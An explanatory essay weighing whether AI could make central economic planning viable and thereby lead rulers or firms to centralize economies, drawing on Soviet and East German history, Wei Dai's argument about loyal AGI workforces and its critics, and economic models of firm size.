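# Would rulers take control of the economy if AI made central planning work?

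## What is a command economy, and what would AI have to fix?

In a command economy, the state dictates what firms produce, which firms produce it and who receives it. In a market economy, buyers and sellers settle these matters among themselves, guided by prices. The Soviet Union built the most complete command economy in the 1930s and kept it largely unchanged until the country broke up in 1991. Command economies have produced less than market economies, and many writers consider this one reason why even rulers who answer to nobody leave much of the economy in private hands. If artificial intelligence (AI) could run a planned economy without that loss of output, a ruler who wanted more power over the population would have one less reason not to take control of the economy. How far this reasoning holds depends first on what caused the loss and which of those causes AI would remove.

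### Command, planning, ownership and control

The term "command economy" translates the German *Befehlswirtschaft*, which was first applied to the Nazi economy, according to *Command Economy*, an encyclopedia entry by the economist Richard Ericson. Ericson defines it as a system that coordinates firms through directives from superiors in an administrative hierarchy, with markets playing only a marginal role. Central planning is narrower and means that one authority sets output and allocation for the whole economy, which is the usual way to make thousands of separate orders fit together. State ownership means that the state holds legal title to firms and land. Economic control is a ruler's power to decide who gets jobs, goods, credit and property, with or without a plan.

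Real economies have combined state ownership and planning in different ways. Under the Nazis, most firms stayed in private hands, but a comparison reproduced in Sleifer (2003), *Falling Behind*, rates firms as having low autonomy over prices, investment and the entry of new competitors, and moderate autonomy over quantities. Ericson's entry also lists the wartime administration of the American economy from 1942 to 1946 as a case of command, although private owners kept their firms there too. China has kept state ownership with much less planning. State firms still produce a good deal of its output, but the reformers after Mao let firms sell on the market once they had met their state targets, as Gmeiner and Harper describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*. A ruler can also exert control without planning production or owning firms. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control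 Could Crush AI’s Promise*, reports that Chinese officials now steer licences, credit and contracts towards politically reliable conglomerates, which still trade in markets.

### Why command economies produced less

The efficiency penalty is the share of output an economy loses by relying on command instead of markets. Economists trace it to three sources, which AI would affect very differently.

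One problem is that knowledge is dispersed. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts an economy runs on (which machine stands idle, which customer would accept a substitute) are scattered among millions of people, and no office can collect them all. A market doesn't need to collect them. When tin runs short, its price rises, and users economize on it without needing to know why. Soviet planners had to do this work by hand, drawing up tens of thousands of "material balances", accounts that set the supply of one good against its planned uses. To keep the job manageable, they planned in broad categories, which left out the detail. Sleifer repeats an example from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, in which a producer meets the target for clothing with far too many green dresses and far too few blue ones. Before Hayek, Ludwig von Mises had made the related objection that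 where nobody owns machines and materials privately, nobody trades them, so planners have no prices by which to tell a cheap method of production from a costly one.

Command economies also had an incentive problem that better information alone would not have fixed. As Ericson explains in *The Demise of the Soviet Union* (2019), a Soviet manager's rewards depended on how superiors judged the manager's service to the plan, and hardly at all on whether the product was useful. Managers judged on tonnage produced the tonnage, but the goods were often shoddy. When a firm overspent, the state covered the difference, so the firm did not have to close. Kornai named this practice the "soft budget constraint". According to Sleifer, firms with no fear of bankruptcy asked for more inputs than they needed, which caused shortages. The shortages then gave every firm a good reason to hoard materials and workers,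 which made the shortages worse. Evidence from Chinese farming suggests that incentives mattered most.

The remaining source is weak innovation. Planners could order a factory to copy a known technology, and they did this quickly and on a huge scale, but outside the military and space programmes they could not order anyone to invent. Rewards were again part of the reason, since a firm with a successful new product gained no claim on extra resources. Planners also disliked duplication. They backed the technical path that looked most promising and treated rival attempts as waste, so they had no alternative ready when that path turned out to be wrong. East German firms did innovate when supplies ran short (metalworks learned to use scrap), but this seldom led to new products. *Innovation Under Central Planning* (Frieling 2021) found no statistically significant link between patents and later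 productivity growth across 16 East German sectors from 1950 to 1989.

More computing power directly addresses only a part of the knowledge problem, namely the arithmetic. The standard tool is the input-output equation of the economist Wassily Leontief. Let *x* be the list of total outputs, *d* the list of what final users want, and *A* a table showing how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other. Then

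*x* = *Ax* + *d*, and therefore *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, that a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and that final users want 100 tonnes of steel. The economy must then produce about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal, the extra steel going into the mines. With thousands of goods this was beyond Soviet clerks. It is easy now: Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, ran the core calculation for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second.

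Planners still have to collect the numbers in *A* and *d*. AI can help by drawing on sales records, factory sensors and telephones, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have modelled what happens when AI makes local knowledge easier to move to the centre. But many of the numbers come from people who could gain by distorting them. Innovation also changes *A* itself, because a new product needs a row and column that the table doesn't yet have. AI could address these two problems only indirectly, by watching managers more closely than a ministry can, or by doing the inventing.

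### How large the loss was in Germany

Germany offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It split in 1949 into a command economy in the East and a market economy in the West, and reunited in 1990. Sleifer estimates that East German output per head was 103 per cent of the Western level in 1936 and about 56 per cent from 1950 to 1989. The later figure understates the productivity gap, because a larger share of the East's population worked. Output per worker kept falling further behind over the same forty years. For manufacturing alone, Beintema and van Ark's *Comparative Productivity in East and West German Manufacturing Before Reunification* puts East German value added per hour in 1987 at 28.6 per cent of the Western figure, and at less than 20 per cent in machinery.

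Sleifer also gives a figure of 31 per cent for output per head in 1991, but this is a poor measure of the penalty because by then East German firms had faced Western competition and fast-rising wages almost overnight. Mertens and Mueller (2020) cite an estimate that only about a tenth of East German workers had jobs in firms that could survive at world prices. That reflects badly on planning, but the collapse of 1990 and 1991 was caused by both the legacy of planning and the shock of leaving it.

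In Sleifer's series, the whole fall in East German output per head relative to the West, from 103 to 56 per cent, happened by 1950, when the command economy had barely begun. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) describes other differences between the two. Reparations cost the East 1,065 Reichsmarks per head, against 23 in the West, and Soviet dismantling helped reduce the East's industrial capital stock to 69 per cent of its 1936 level by 1948. About a fifth of the population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left had more schooling than the West Germans they joined. Eastern manufacturing had also been somewhat less productive before the war. Nobody can calculate output properly for an economy without market prices, and estimates of the gap differ. Becker and colleagues put the East at less than half the Western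 level by the end of the command economy, lower than Sleifer's 56 per cent, while *The Nasty Gap*, from the IWH, an economic research institute in Halle, puts the gap in 1949 at only a third.

However, Ritschl and Vonyó (2014) conclude in *The roots of economic failure* that dismantling alone cannot account for the East's poor showing between 1945 and 1950. Ritschl calculates in *An Exercise in Futility* that capital per worker was about the same in both halves of the country around 1950, because so many people had left the East. A poor economy beside a rich one can also copy its machines and methods, and under decent institutions it usually grows faster for a time. East Germany had forty years to catch up in this way and closed none of the gap in output per head. That failure is stronger evidence against the command system than the gap itself. The German record doesn't give a precise estimate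 of how much output the system lost, but it fits a loss of tens of per cent much better than a loss of a few per cent.

### Three meanings of "viable"

The claim that AI would make central planning viable may mean that a computer could work out a consistent plan, that the planned economy would produce as much as a market economy, or that it would produce more. Gmeiner and Harper distinguish whether AI can plan an economy at all from whether it can do as well as a free market or better. For a claim about rulers, we also need to distinguish doing as well as a market from doing better.

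A little algebra shows why. Let *V* be what extra control is worth to a ruler, *Y* the output of the market economy, *p* the efficiency penalty, and *C* every other cost of taking over, such as resistance from army officers and business owners. The ruler gains from taking control when

*V* > *pY* + *C*.

If AI only makes the plan computable, *p* does not change, and a ruler deterred by the lost output is still deterred. If planning matches the market, *p* falls to zero, and a ruler gains from taking control if *V* exceeds *C*. If planning beats the market, *p* turns negative. Even a ruler who does not value control then has a reason to centralize, and one who declines may fall behind rival states. If *C* is larger than *V*, however, reducing *p* to zero does not change the ruler's decision. *C* is then the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle whose removal would change what the ruler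 does.

Matching the market is also harder than it looks, because private firms use AI too. If AI raised planned output and market output by the same proportion, *p* would not change.

Fernández Salguero's simulation, published in June 2026, seems at first sight to support the boldest of the three claims. It compares a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner estimates demand with an error of about 3 per cent, solves the input-output equation and tops up the supply of essential goods. In the ordinary market, 140 firms adjust output to expected profit over ten rounds while prices respond to shortages. The other market, a "meta-market", has smoother prices and more hedging. A scoring function combines eleven kinds of failure, from unmet need to corruption, into a single loss. The planner's average loss was 0.10 in ten training worlds and 0.11 in five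 further ones, compared with about 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The planner beat both markets in all fifteen worlds under every weighting of the eleven failures, and in a hundred additional worlds. It also stayed ahead in an algorithmic search for conditions that would defeat it.

Fernández Salguero himself attributes much of the planner's win to the model's design. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 sectors (41 per cent) have no firm and none can enter, whereas the planner sets a target for every sector. Only the planner uses the table of inputs. The score counts violations of people's rights, but the program fixes the planner's violations at zero. The planner's rule for essential goods directly targets one of the things the score measures, and the markets have no such rule. Innovation appears only as a penalty term, so neither side can invent anything. Running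 more worlds cannot correct for these advantages, because they are present in every one. The claim that a plan is computable still stands, and he concludes that computation "is not the binding constraint" on planning.

The simulation also tests honesty, and a participant who exaggerates their needs gains nothing. That result depends on an auditor who cannot be bribed and who already has a good estimate of the true need. Gmeiner and Harper's argument starts with the people this assumption leaves out. Officials must still choose the goals of an AI planner. Programmers must turn those goals into an objective function, which gives them discretion that the officials can hardly check. Managers and local officials who supply the data can falsify it to divert resources their way. Their incentive to do so grows as the plan covers more of the economy, because once private enterprise is closed off,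 deceiving the planner becomes the main way left to get ahead. A system built to detect departures from the plan would also flag an honest entrepreneur's new business as an anomaly.

Gmeiner and Harper also doubt that AI can clean and interpret enough data to plan even a small economy. Those doubts are based on the AI of some years ago, so relying on them would be unwise. The argument about incentives is stronger, although it doesn't apply equally to everyone involved. Sensors could replace many human reports and AI could replace many managers, leaving fewer people with something to hide, but whoever sets the goals would still have their own interests.

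They add that without market prices nobody can discover the most valued use of a resource, because a plan ranks uses by the planners' goals. Consumers lose from this, but a ruler who chose the goals may consider the plan a success if it puts tanks ahead of refrigerators and the tanks arrive. The losses that deter a ruler can therefore be smaller than those the population bears, and AI would need to remove only the ruler's share to change the ruler's calculation.

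## Why do some writers expect AI to lead rulers to take over the economy?

Gmeiner and Harper doubt that AI planning would work, because managers and officials would keep deceiving the planner. Writers who expect AI to lead rulers to take over the economy assume instead that loyal AI workers would replace the people who deceive. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-run risks of AI, makes the argument in a short post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai asks how large an organization could grow if artificial general intelligence (AGI) did all its work. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do.

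### The argument step by step

Companies gain from size, for example by spreading the fixed cost of research over more sales. Dai explains that they eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of this cost arises because people want different things. Employees hide their mistakes, managers protect their departments, and the firm pays auditors to watch both. Dai expects these costs almost to disappear in a company whose workers were all AIs "aligned" to the chief executive, meaning that they tried to do what the chief executive wanted.

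Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI can do nearly all the work in an economy, and its makers can align every copy to one person or a small group.
2. Conflicting aims among people are the main thing that stops organizations from growing, so a loyal AI workforce could run an organization of any size.
3. Size keeps its advantages, so a single AI in control of everything would produce more than many competing firms.
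4. At least one state will see this and nationalize all its productive resources, perhaps under an AI aligned to a supreme leader.
5. That state will pull ahead, and other states must copy it or fall behind.

Dai is therefore making the boldest of the claims about viable planning: the efficiency penalty would turn negative.

The idea of a loyal workforce predates Dai's 2019 post. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined software copies of human brains. An employer or a government could test one copy thoroughly for its loyalties, save it, duplicate it billions of times, and replace each duplicate with a fresh one before experience changed its values. Shulman thought such copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy of uniform opinions, which might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. A commenter under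 Dai's post pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made many of Dai's points in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that an AI with "perfectly loyal parts" would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. Neither Shulman nor Bostrom was arguing about nationalization. Dai thinks AGI could support larger organizations than Shulman's brain copies could, because copies of one AGI could specialize and probably stay loyal, whereas an organization that gives each job to the emulated person who does it best ends up with many different people and their conflicting aims.

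### Does loyalty make size cheap?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Dai in the comments. When Shah worked in large companies, he struggled because the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too big and complicated to understand, not because he wanted something different from the company. Even perfectly loyal workers would have to tell one another what they know, and that could take a lot of time and effort.

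Dai replied that most of the expense comes from dishonesty. A monopolist, for example, would like to charge each buyer a penny less than the product is worth to that buyer, but can't find out that value by asking, since every buyer would name a low figure. The monopolist settles for one price, and some sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. Copies of one AGI could ask each other and believe the answer. Moving information around would still cost something, but Dai considers this much smaller. If running everything from the top were too cumbersome, the controller could adopt a model that Dai credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Each division works like a separate company, and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them brings a gain.

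Shah saw a drawback to having one giant firm. Separate companies can fail individually, and seeing which ones fail is informative, but the divisions of a single firm survive together. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, so the controller could close any that lost money. Shah had been picturing each division as the only producer in its field, with no rival to compare it with. He wasn't sure it would be, and he guessed that the effect was small.

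It may be larger than Dai guessed. Command economies innovated badly partly because they treated rival attempts as waste. Dai's controller could fund rival attempts, and loyal workers would report honestly on each one's progress. But the controller would have to keep funding duplication that looks wasteful at the time, and nobody else could fund an approach it had rejected.

Hanson was sceptical of this idea. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that people who agree completely on values can still coordinate badly. He observed that teams and firms achieve a good deal of loyalty, but nations achieve much less. Copies of a mind that learn different jobs may also be impossible to merge again, so an organization that insists on uniform workers loses much of what its specialists learned. He thought that property, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains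 from coordination, and that shared values would justify organizations somewhat larger than today's but not one that covers a civilization.

Hanson's evidence about teams and nations comes from people, whose loyalty can't be copied, so it is limited evidence about a workforce of identical AIs. His point about specialists does apply directly to such a workforce. Dai took the general doubt seriously and asked Hanson which other factors he had in mind, but got no answer. Shah, by contrast, eventually accepted that conflicting aims do significantly more harm than the other problems of size.

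Both agreed that there would be an exception if advanced AI arrived as many separate services, each built for its own task, as the researcher Eric Drexler had proposed it might. The services' aims would then conflict, and a large organization would again have to police those conflicts. Dai thought this would give anyone who could build a unified AGI a strong reason to do so.

### Could one controller outproduce a market?

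A perfectly loyal AI workforce would not be enough for Dai's conclusion, because competing firms could employ loyal AI too. The single controller also needs some advantage that separate firms lack. One possible advantage, described in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, is that monopolies in different industries can merge and then supply each other at cost.

Suppose that one company makes all the steel and another makes all the cars. The steel for a car costs $20,000 to produce, the carmaker has no other costs, and at a price of *P* thousand dollars the public buys 100 − *P* cars. If the steelmaker charges *w* thousand dollars for a car's worth of steel, the carmaker earns most by selling (100 − *w*)/2 cars. Knowing this, the steelmaker earns most by charging $60,000. Cars then cost $80,000 and 20 people buy one. If the companies merge, steel costs the merged company only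 $20,000 per car, so it earns most by cutting the price of a car to $60,000 and selling 40. Buyers pay less, and the owners' joint profit rises from $1.2 million to $1.6 million.

Merging removes the mark-up between the two firms, but the public still pays one. The merged company charges $60,000 for a car that costs $20,000 to make, and the public would buy 80 cars if the price were $20,000. Dai expects all such losses to disappear in the extreme case where one AGI controls the whole economy. That requires the controller either to sell at cost or to know what each buyer is willing to pay. A ruler might prefer to keep the mark-up, which works like a tax but doesn't need a vote.

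Prices also raise the older question of how the controller would know what to produce. According to critics of his 2026 *Financial Times* column, Martin Sandbu asked whether AI undermines Hayek's argument against central planning. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply from a Dutch pension investor, grants that AI could perhaps work out how many shoes people need and who can make them most cheaply. It objects that some of the relevant facts do not exist yet. Consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, and Apple learned how many people wanted one by selling it. An AI could run experiments too, but somebody would have to decide which ideas to fund and which failed ones to try again. In a market, millions of firms, investors and customers make those decisions independently.

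A far angrier reply, Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, says Sandbu would have AI infer what people want from the prices in vast numbers of transactions. It objects that if an AI allocated everything, those transactions would never take place, and the AI would have nothing to learn from.

In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib help sort out these objections by distinguishing between eliciting knowledge, or getting people to reveal it, and aggregating it, or combining what they have already supplied. Computers are good at aggregating. But much economic knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words. They reveal it only when they choose among real products at real prices. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib trace to a later essay by Hayek, the knowledge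 doesn't exist until people make the choice. In American electricity markets, for example, regional operators collect bids and offers for power, sometimes for every five minutes, and a central algorithm then decides which plants will run, as Streetwise Professor describes. The algorithm aggregates the bids and offers, but it depends on buyers and sellers to submit them.

Goldstein and Salib add an argument from the fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Under perfect competition and with no market failure, a market reaches a "Pareto-efficient" outcome, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so no plan could make everyone better off. They argue that even a superintelligent and benevolent AI, planning in a world with no information problems and nothing left to invent, could only match the market, perhaps with lower running costs.

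The theorem does not refute Dai's argument, because the gains Dai describes come from monopoly and hidden information, two of the conditions under which the theorem fails. Goldstein and Salib recognize that market failure is the crucial question. They answer that AI will reduce market failures too, by making it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts, and that democracies can break up monopolies, as the United States broke up Standard Oil.

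Their answer seriously weakens Dai's case in the steel and car example. If several steelmakers and several carmakers competed, cars would sell for close to $20,000, which is better for the public than the merger. And if contracts cost little to write, the two monopolies could stay separate and still remove the extra mark-up, with the steelmaker selling at cost in return for a fixed fee. The advantage Dai describes would remain mainly where competition is wasteful, as when companies build duplicate power grids, and where hidden information prevents good deals even when AI writes the contracts. Nobody has shown that such cases are common enough for one controller to outproduce a market that also uses AI.

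The point about eliciting knowledge is a weaker objection to Dai's argument. A single owner could still run shops, post prices and watch what people buy. If the workers are AIs, copying a skilled one also copies its skill, even if it can't explain what it does. But the owner would lose the variety of independent bets on products that nobody has tried.

### Would a state do it, and would others have to follow?

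Shah expected law and politics to stop private companies from merging into one. He said that monopolies would often like to merge today, but the law prevents them. Dai doubted that the law prevents mergers between monopolies in different industries, because the legal test is whether a merger reduces competition. Both admitted that they were unsure of the law. Dai also argued that countries that compete with one another have reason to restrain oversized companies, because such companies currently make an economy less efficient. If AI made giant companies efficient, competition between countries would weaken these restraints. Dai conceded that these laws also exist because voters fear concentrated power, and that this fear would persist in countries where it influences policy.

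Shah thought that fear was the main explanation. He also pointed out that one AGI could run a whole economy only if the government agreed, so he thought the danger came from governments that citizens no longer control. In the Alignment Newsletter, he called Dai's argument "quite compelling" if people can build and align human-level AGI. He thought the argument should mainly make people worry more about stable authoritarian regimes, but he acknowledged that competition between countries could weaken the institutions that keep companies in check.

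Other writers disagree about how well those institutions would hold. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and she doubts that they would automatically constrain someone with a vast AI workforce. Goldstein and Salib are more confident. They discuss the related fear that one institution could fix its values in place forever, and note that no institution in history has had uncontested economic and military dominance. They see no obvious way for one to gain it if AGI arrives in liberal democracies, where rival groups would have little reason to consent. This reasoning does not apply to states that are already authoritarian.

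Shah asked why other states would have to follow if one such state centralized and became more productive. Unlike an inefficient company, which goes bankrupt, an inefficient country carries on. Its voters may choose a new government, but he thought competition to please voters was much less dangerous. Dai first replied that countries are ultimately competing for influence over the far future, including the resources of space. Shah objected that this would motivate only governments that had thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this particular argument and trusted it enough to act, and that nothing would correct the others along the way.

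Dai then admitted having oversimplified and listed more immediate pressures: authoritarian governments would drift towards centralization for political reasons, some other countries lack strong laws against market concentration, and leaders and voters everywhere want military power, diplomatic weight and prestige. Dai had earlier recalled that many people in the West favoured planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, but noted that the episode was also a warning against forecasting from theory. Shah agreed that direct military competition would create pressure to follow countries that centralized.

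The faster economies grow, the stronger the pressure would be. Shulman considered economies that double every few weeks, and thought that a nation with a clear lead might disarm the rest. If one economy doubles every four weeks and another grows a tenth faster from the same starting point, the faster one is about two and a half times as large after a year. With growth of 3 and 3.3 per cent a year, the gap is only about 0.3 per cent. Shah's objection is therefore strong at familiar growth rates but much weaker at the rates Shulman considered.

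To keep widening its lead over rivals, a centralized economy must grow faster, not just produce more. Merging the steel and car monopolies raises output only once, so a rival that lacks this gain falls behind by a fixed proportion. Sustained faster growth would also require the centralized economy to be better at research. Dai believes it would be, because a unified AGI could work on improving itself without its parts having conflicting aims. But the history of planned economies counts against this, as does the loss of the independent bets that separate firms make on new ideas. The claim that rivals would have to follow is therefore weakest on innovation.

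### Forced to centralize, or free to

In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that concentrating power in a central authority would be a major concern even if AI could do all the data collection and computing that markets do, which he called a very big if. He wrote that Stalin had enough information and caused the Ukrainian famine by using it to extract grain, not by failing to compute the right allocation. Acemoglu also saw milder dangers in a few private companies controlling information, and wanted regulation to keep it dispersed. He was warning about what a planner might do with power and did not predict that rulers would seize it. His example also involves a ruler with aims of his own, whereas a ruler in Dai's original argument only needs to want to keep up with rivals.

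Two arguments that AI will lead rulers to take over the economy are easy to confuse. The first is that competition will force states to centralize, even if their rulers would rather not. This requires central control to be more efficient than markets, and falling behind other states to be dangerous enough to overcome resistance at home. The second is that some rulers already want control over the economy, and AI will reduce the efficiency they lose by taking it. In this case, central control can still be less efficient than markets, as long as the loss is small enough that the benefits to the ruler outweigh all the drawbacks.

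The objections from Shah and from Goldstein and Salib apply mostly to the claim about competition. A ruler who wants control for its own sake has reason to seek it whether or not less efficient countries disappear. A theorem about Pareto efficiency wouldn't deter such a ruler either, because an outcome that can't be improved for everyone can still be improved for the ruler at other people's expense. Dai already relies partly on this motive in the revised answer, which predicts that authoritarian governments will centralize for political reasons.

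The claim about affordability assumes that lost output is what has held such rulers back, an assumption Dai and Shah never examined. If fear of officers and business owners is what restrains these rulers, reducing the output lost to planning will not lead them to take control. The claim about competition has no direct test, because no economy has yet run on a perfectly loyal AI workforce. But rulers have been deciding for a century whether to take control of economies knowing that output would fall, and their decisions are evidence about what restrains them.

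## Would firms centralize as well?

Private owners could also use AI to centralize an economy by absorbing other businesses, as Dai predicted. A ruler would then face a few giant firms instead of thousands of small ones. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) share Dai's suspicion that the usual obstacles to a firm's growth are human limits that would not hold back AI.

### A headquarters and its managers

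Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this suspicion in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can build up the chain's reputation. No contract can specify this effort in enough detail for a court to enforce it, so each party puts in only as much as it expects to gain from. The parties first agree who will own the cafés' premises and ovens. Each then puts in its effort and bears the cost. Finally, they produce together and bargain over the proceeds.

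Each party's share depends on how it would manage if the bargaining failed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a standard rule called the Shapley value, under which each party receives the average of what it adds when the three join the business one at a time, taken over every possible order. In half of the orders a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, which may be a decent living if she owns her oven but is nothing if she doesn't. If she owns it, learning more about her customers raises what she could earn alone, so she has more reason to learn. Everyone ends up cooperating whoever owns the ovens, so ownership affects output only through the effort people made before the bargaining.

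Two numbers decide which arrangement works better. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters controls both cafés' assets instead of one. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of her effort's value that she could still realize without headquarters. Write *v* for the value of a little more effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café's assets. If headquarters owns everything, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λ*v*/6. If she owns her café, it is *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

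λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns everything as when it doesn't. So when the inequality holds, central ownership yields a higher total surplus (the value of output minus the cost of effort). If a manager could realize a fifth of the value alone, the inequality would hold only if joint control made her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

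A large chain has more cafés than its headquarters can keep track of. Let *N* be the number of cafés, and *K* the number whose information headquarters can process in time to coordinate them. Only those *K* cafés produce the coordination gain. If the managers are all alike, central ownership yields the higher surplus whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.2. If headquarters can handle only ten cafés, λ must exceed about 12, so joint control would have to make a manager's effort twelve times as valuable. That is hard to imagine in the café trade. If AI lets headquarters handle 50, the threshold drops to 2.4. With all 100, it is about 1.2, so a 25% gain from coordination would be enough.

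The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since central ownership can be better even with a smaller λ, for instance if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'. The falling threshold therefore shows that AI strengthens the case for central ownership, but not at what point the cafés should change hands. The comparison also assumes that headquarters owns either all the cafés or none. If headquarters could handle ten cafés, it would make more sense to buy ten and leave the other 90 to their managers, so firms might grow gradually as *K* rises.

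### Knowledge that can move

More processing capacity would be no use if the managers' knowledge stayed in their heads. Suppose that an oven is worth nothing without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Even if headquarters owns both ovens, when it bargains with one manager, the other oven is useless to them because the person who knows its customers is absent, so owning both brings no coordination gain in that bargain. Taking away a manager's oven then only destroys her fallback, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that total surplus is higher when managers own their cafés, however much information headquarters can process. This result applies Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge to the question of who should own assets.

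AI changes this result if it can learn what managers know from sales records, transcripts and sensors. The knowledge and the oven can then move to headquarters together, and the earlier inequality applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a shopkeeper who once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now learn this from checkout data. Headquarters must also be able to process the knowledge it receives, since moving it there is little help if headquarters can take in only a tenth of it.

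### What happened in American shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the pattern they expect in American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran an expert system at headquarters that used forecasts of customer traffic to set each shop's baking schedule and the times for handing out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it was generating each store's replenishment orders automatically. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock.

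Over the same decades, large retailers took over much of the trade. The four largest had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across American private industry, the share of the top four firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, much more in sales than in staff.

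Nearly all of this happened before advanced AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. The link between computers and firm size is also only a correlation. Computers may have helped big firms grow, but big firms can also afford more computers. Walmart is a weak precedent for a command economy because it plans inside a market. It buys from suppliers at negotiated prices, and customers who dislike its choices can shop elsewhere.

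The trend does not continue in more recent figures. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that listed AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, when that share grew one standard deviation faster in one industry than in another, the leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025 the relationship almost disappeared. They explain this by the fixed cost of adopting AI. Large firms can afford it first, and they gain an advantage over their rivals until AI becomes cheap enough for small firms. In their model, concentration starts to fall once about 15 per cent of firms use AI. About 18 per cent of American firms now use it.

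These too are correlations, and the explanation leaves out the change that matters most to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, which is AI helping headquarters run a larger organization. In the model of Firooz and colleagues, firms only buy AI as an input, much as they might buy better machines. The recent figures are therefore evidence against a steady drift towards giant firms so far, but they can't rule out a later one.

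### Could AI strengthen the managers instead?

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Avi Goldfarb argues that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to independent businesses. Much of a franchise's success comes from headquarters' knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a café owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb adds that small sellers can already get many of the benefits of coordination from platforms such as Shopify while making their own business decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Sam Altman's prediction of one-person companies worth a billion dollars as a sign of concentration, but Goldfarb replies that it could equally mean that individuals will compete with corporations.

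Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipated part of this objection. They accept that moving knowledge outwards can make local ownership workable where it wasn't before, but they think headquarters will keep its advantage wherever the cafés' decisions depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of λ and whether coordination requires common ownership. Goldfarb has the better case on the second point, because the managers in the model can't make deals with each other without headquarters, which excludes much of what happens in a market. The model also has no rival chain, so although it can show that one chain should own its cafés, it can't show that one owner should replace all the chains. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with the step from this model to conclusions about command economies.

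Goldfarb's argument also requires AI to spread widely. He expects it to, as personal computers and the internet did, and he thinks the chapter gives no reason why it wouldn't. AI has spread quickly so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that around the turn of the year 18 per cent of firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in at least one business function, and that use was substantially higher in large firms.

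Evidence from start-ups offers some support for Goldfarb. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that American start-ups built around AI had 25 per cent fewer people than other start-ups of the same age and industry, and a smaller proportion of managers. But headcount is becoming a poor measure of a firm's size, because a company with ten employees could also run ten thousand AI agents.

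Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other forces that could keep decisions local. Some knowledge may be hard to write down, especially about rare cases with little data. A radio signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide for itself. Contracts between AIs still wouldn't cover every event, and somebody on the spot would need authority to deal with the rest. People may also want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Better AI doesn't weaken legal limits, however. Competition authorities can block mergers, and privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling its data, even where a larger firm would be more efficient.

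A newer model from Google DeepMind suggests that the change, if it comes, could be sudden. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate how good AI is at its tasks from how well many AIs work together. Better task skills raise a firm's output without changing its best size. Better coordination raises the best size itself. In their worked example the best number of workers is

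*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1,

where *y* measures coordination. A firm does best with 6 workers when *y* is 0.75, with 34 when it is 0.95 and with 174 when it is 0.99. Once *y* reaches 1 there is no best size, and above that level a single giant firm takes over any sufficiently large market.

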